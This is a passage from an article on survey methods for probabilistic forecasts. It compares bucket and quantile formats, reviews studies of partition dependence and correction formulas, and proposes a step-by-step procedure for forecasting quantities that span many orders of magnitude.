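| Average best estimate | 7.66% | 7.68% |
| Average mean of the bucket forecast | 5.94% | 7.08% |
| Average standard deviation | 1.96 points | 1.43 points |
| Average number of buckets used | 3.23 | 3.17 |
| People who used an open bucket | 32% | 10% |
| Forecasts with more than one peak | 9% | 3% |
| Correlation of best estimate and bucket mean | 0.29 | 0.93 |

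The drop in the use of open buckets is a clear gain, and people found the personal scale no harder to use.

The consistency figures need more caution because part of the rise in correlation follows from the design. Someone who ignored the numbers and filled in the middle buckets would look inconsistent on the standard scale but perfectly consistent on the personal one. The difference was also smaller, at 0.47 against 0.77, after the researchers removed the top 1 percent of estimates.

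Bucket width still affected measured uncertainty on the personal scale. People used about three buckets on both scales, but the buckets are narrower near the centre, so the measured uncertainty fell by 27 percent. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was really that much more certain. On a logarithmic scale, centring the buckets could similarly reduce the pull towards the question writer's midpoint, but the spread could still depend on whether each bucket covers a factor of three or ten.

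Two randomised experiments in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025) support the same approach. Moving the scale closer to households' current expectations improved their answers, and centring it on each household's own estimate improved them most. Both experiments were about inflation, where most people have at least a rough idea of recent values.

Another option is to let people set the ends of the scale as well. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2024), in *Personalized Response Scales in Inflation Expectations Surveys*, registered a test in which some participants state a minimum and maximum, from which the survey builds the buckets. Economists have used a similar method for household income, but Becker and colleagues note that its designers, Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, warned against treating people's first answers as real limits.

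When forecasters choose the range that a form divides into buckets, their hasty first answers can replace the question writer's bucket edges as the source of distortion. This seems especially relevant to very uncertain quantities. Suppose two forecasters have the same belief, but one casually gives a range of 1,000 to 1 million and the other gives 100 to 10 million. If the form divides each range into six buckets and both use all six, one forecast will cover three orders of magnitude and the other five.

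### Placing balls in a picture

Buckets can work well when people know the quantity and the divisions are natural. Goldstein and Rothschild showed 619 people a rapid sequence of 100 numbers between 1 and 10, drawn from a bag, then asked them to predict another 100 draws. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one for each number. Another group imagined the balls lined up from smallest to largest and gave the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th.

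| | Virtual balls | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly correct answers | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Change when the same numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Only about 40 percent of the people who stated quantiles gave them in ascending order. Even after the researchers removed everyone else, the average individual error was 26 percent larger than with the balls, although the group averages were equally accurate. The 80 percent ranges calculated from the balls contained about 82 percent of the possible draws, compared with 48 percent for the ranges from stated quantiles.

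This need not contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, who recommended quantiles, because they measured how consistently people performed on real forecasting questions, while Goldstein and Rothschild measured how well people could reproduce frequencies they had just seen. The ten columns also matched the ten possible numbers, so nobody had to decide where one bucket should end and another begin. A forecaster of a new epidemic has no such frequencies to recall, and someone has to choose the bucket boundaries.

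The averaged pictures resembled the true distributions, including the lopsided ones. A strong pull towards equal shares would have made the pictures flatter. This fits the earlier evidence that the pull weakens when people have good information, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy across ten orders of magnitude.

A hundred balls are also too few for a very long scale, because the smallest probability above zero is 1 percent. One ball placed between 1 billion and 10 billion would add about 32 million to the mean if it is valued at the bucket's geometric midpoint. A program could offer balls that each represent less than 1 percent for the outer buckets, but this might encourage people to put balls there.

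### Correcting answers from preset buckets

An organisation with years of bucket forecasts may want to keep using buckets. The simplest correction is to average the answers from several bucket layouts, but this only partly helps. The forecaster described earlier, who believed there was a 10 percent chance of a number above 10,000, reported 17 percent with three buckets and 27 percent with six. The average, 22 percent, is still more than twice what she believed.

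The difference between layouts is more useful than their average because an analyst can use it to estimate w, the weight on equal shares, and then work back to the average belief. In the American inflation experiment by Becker and colleagues, splitting the buckets between −2 and 2 percent implied a w of about 0.32. On the original scale, people gave that range a 13 percent chance, and its equal share was 20 percent. The equal share accounts for 0.32 × 20, or 6.4, of the 13 points. Dividing the other 6.6 by 1 − w, or 0.68, gives a corrected belief of 9.7 percent.

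With the weights of 53 and 36 percent from the scales with merged buckets, the same calculation gives 28 percent for inflation between −4 and 4 percent and 73 percent for −8 to 8, compared with the 34 and 68 percent people stated on the original scale. The figure for −8 to 8 rises because that range's equal share, 60 percent, was lower than what people apparently believed.

These corrections are much less certain than they look because each scale had only about 100 respondents. The published significance test for the range from −2 to 2 percent implies a standard error of about 2.7 points on a difference of 4.3 points. A rough 90 percent interval for w runs from zero to 65 percent. Even if the original 13 percent were exact, that interval would allow a corrected belief anywhere from almost zero to 13 percent.

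In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu derived a correction from a property of the weighted-average model that they studied under the name interior additivity. They report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. Threshold questions show why subtraction can help. The forecaster with w = 0.3 answers six questions, each of which has only two possible outcomes:

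| Will the number be | Belief | Stated | Stated, to the nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000? | 40% | 43% | 45% |
| above 10,000? | 10% | 22% | 20% |
| above 100,000? | 3% | 17.1% | 15% |
| above 1 million? | 1% | 15.7% | 15% |
| above 10 million? | 0.2% | 15.1% | 15% |
| between 1,000 and 10,000? | 30% | 36% | 35% |

The equal share of 50 percent adds 15 points to every answer. Subtracting "above 10,000" from "above 1,000" cancels those points and leaves 21 percent for the range in between. When asked about that range directly, she says 36 percent. The 15-point gap is half of w, so w is 0.3. The analyst then divides 21 percent by 1 − w, or 0.7, to get her true belief of 30 percent. The same method recovers every other belief in the table.

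The correction fails badly if she rounds. In the last column, subtraction gives 25 percent and the direct answer is 35 percent, so w appears to be 0.2. The corrected belief for 1,000 to 10,000 is fine at 31 percent, but the corrected chance of a number above 10 million is 6 percent, about thirty times her belief. If that 6 percent were placed between 10 million and 100 million, it would add about 2 million to a mean that should be 98,000. Rounding is a serious practical problem because most professional inflation forecasts consist largely of multiples of five.

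Zeros cause another problem. The weighted-average model gives every bucket at least w/n, but the Bundesbank's respondents used only about three of ten buckets. With w = 0.3, the correction would estimate a respondent's belief for each empty bucket at about −4 percent. An analyst can apply the correction to group averages, where zeros are rare, or use a different model.

Suleymanov designed his model partly to separate beliefs from biased reports. To reverse the bias, an analyst raises each stated probability to the power 1/λ and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. This correction leaves empty buckets empty, but its accuracy depends on using the right formula. Suppose the forecaster in the six-bucket example follows the weighted average, but an analyst corrects her report with Suleymanov's formula and his best-fitting λ of 0.69. Her stated chance of a number above 10,000 falls from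 27 to 15 percent, closer to the true 10 percent. The mean falls from 1.8 million to about 870,000, still nine times too high.

Earlier answers can also bias later ones. The model that Prava and colleagues developed for online forms and workbooks combines the expert's belief, partition dependence and two kinds of carryover. A grant summary on Grantome describes what appears to be the same approach. People sometimes repeat an earlier answer and sometimes calculate a new one from earlier answers. The researchers ask several questions with different categories, then find the beliefs and weights that best fit all the answers. They found partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people.

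The second kind of carryover would make the subtraction method fail. If the forecaster works out the probability of "between 1,000 and 10,000" by subtracting 22 from 43, she will answer 21 percent instead of 36. The analyst will find no gap, conclude that w is zero and leave the exaggerated tail uncorrected. Asking the questions in separate sessions, or of different people, should reduce this risk.

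Becker and colleagues show that a constant bias doesn't disappear when analysts look only at changes over time. If the scale is centred on zero and pulls people's answers 30 percent of the way towards the centre, someone whose inflation forecast rises from 2 to 8 percent will report a rise from 1.4 to 5.6 percent. The measured change is then 4.2 percentage points instead of 6.

They recommend evenly spaced buckets or a scale centred on each person's estimate. If an organisation has to change its scale, they suggest giving the old and new versions to different people at the same time, so that analysts can measure how much the change shifts the answers. For logarithmic buckets, even spacing would mean equal ratios between successive boundaries, but the choice of ratio would still be arbitrary.

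### A procedure for ten orders of magnitude

Suppose a question writer wants to know how many devices a new computer worm will infect, which could be anywhere from 1 to 10 billion. The steps below combine the designs that seem most suitable. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, or any single step on a comparably wide logarithmic scale, so each step is labeled either "tested only on natural scales" or "untested".

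1. Ask for a best estimate before showing any scale, and let people type it. Starting with the estimate keeps the bucket scale from anchoring it, and the later buckets need it as their centre. The form should repeat the number in words, such as "forty thousand", to catch missing zeros. *Tested only on natural scales; repeating the number in words is untested.*

2. Ask for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles in separate questions, with wording such as "There is a 1-in-20 chance that the number will be higher than ___". Reject answers that are out of order. *Tested only on natural scales, mainly for reliability.*

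3. Show people what their answers imply and let them revise. For example: "Your range runs from 400 to 4 million, so the top is 10,000 times the bottom." This might reveal ranges that people didn't intend, but expectations should be modest. When Welsh and Begg showed people values outside their ranges and invited them to reconsider, their hit rate hardly changed. *Untested in this form.*

4. If the decision depends on the mean, ask for the 99th percentile as well. Eyting and Schmidt propose asking about extreme percentiles, though their experiment stopped at the 25th and 75th. The extra answer narrows down the tail but can't fix its shape above the 99th percentile. *Untested.*

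5. Give a random group of forecasters buckets centred on their own estimates, with equal ratios between the edges. For an estimate of 40,000, a tenfold central bucket would run from about 13,000 to 126,000, and a threefold one from about 23,000 to 69,000. Assign the two widths at random. If the forecasts with tenfold buckets turn out about twice as wide in orders of magnitude, people are probably filling in a similar number of buckets whatever the width, and their spread shouldn't be taken literally. *Centring is tested only on natural scales; equal ratios are untested.*

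6. Ask another random group about a few thresholds that matter for the decision, such as 1 million and 100 million devices. Compare the answers with the probabilities that the first group's percentiles imply. If one group gives 20 percent to more than 1 million and the other 5 percent, publish both figures, because a single average would hide how much the format matters. *Untested as a check on logarithmic forecasts.*

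7. Estimate the pull towards equal shares only from group averages and only if the groups are large. Publish the uncorrected answers next to the corrected ones, and try at least two formulas. If they disagree by a factor of two or more about the mean, the correction isn't reliable enough to use for it. *Preliminary tests on natural scales only.*

8. Combine the percentiles across people by taking the median of each, and show how far individuals disagree. Report a mean only with the assumption about the top 1 or 5 percent beside it, and show how the mean changes under a heavier tail. *Untested as a way to make logarithmic forecasts more accurate.*

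9. Keep the form the same in later rounds. If it has to change, give the old and new forms to random halves of the panel for at least one round and record the difference. *Proposed for inflation surveys, but untested on logarithmic scales.*
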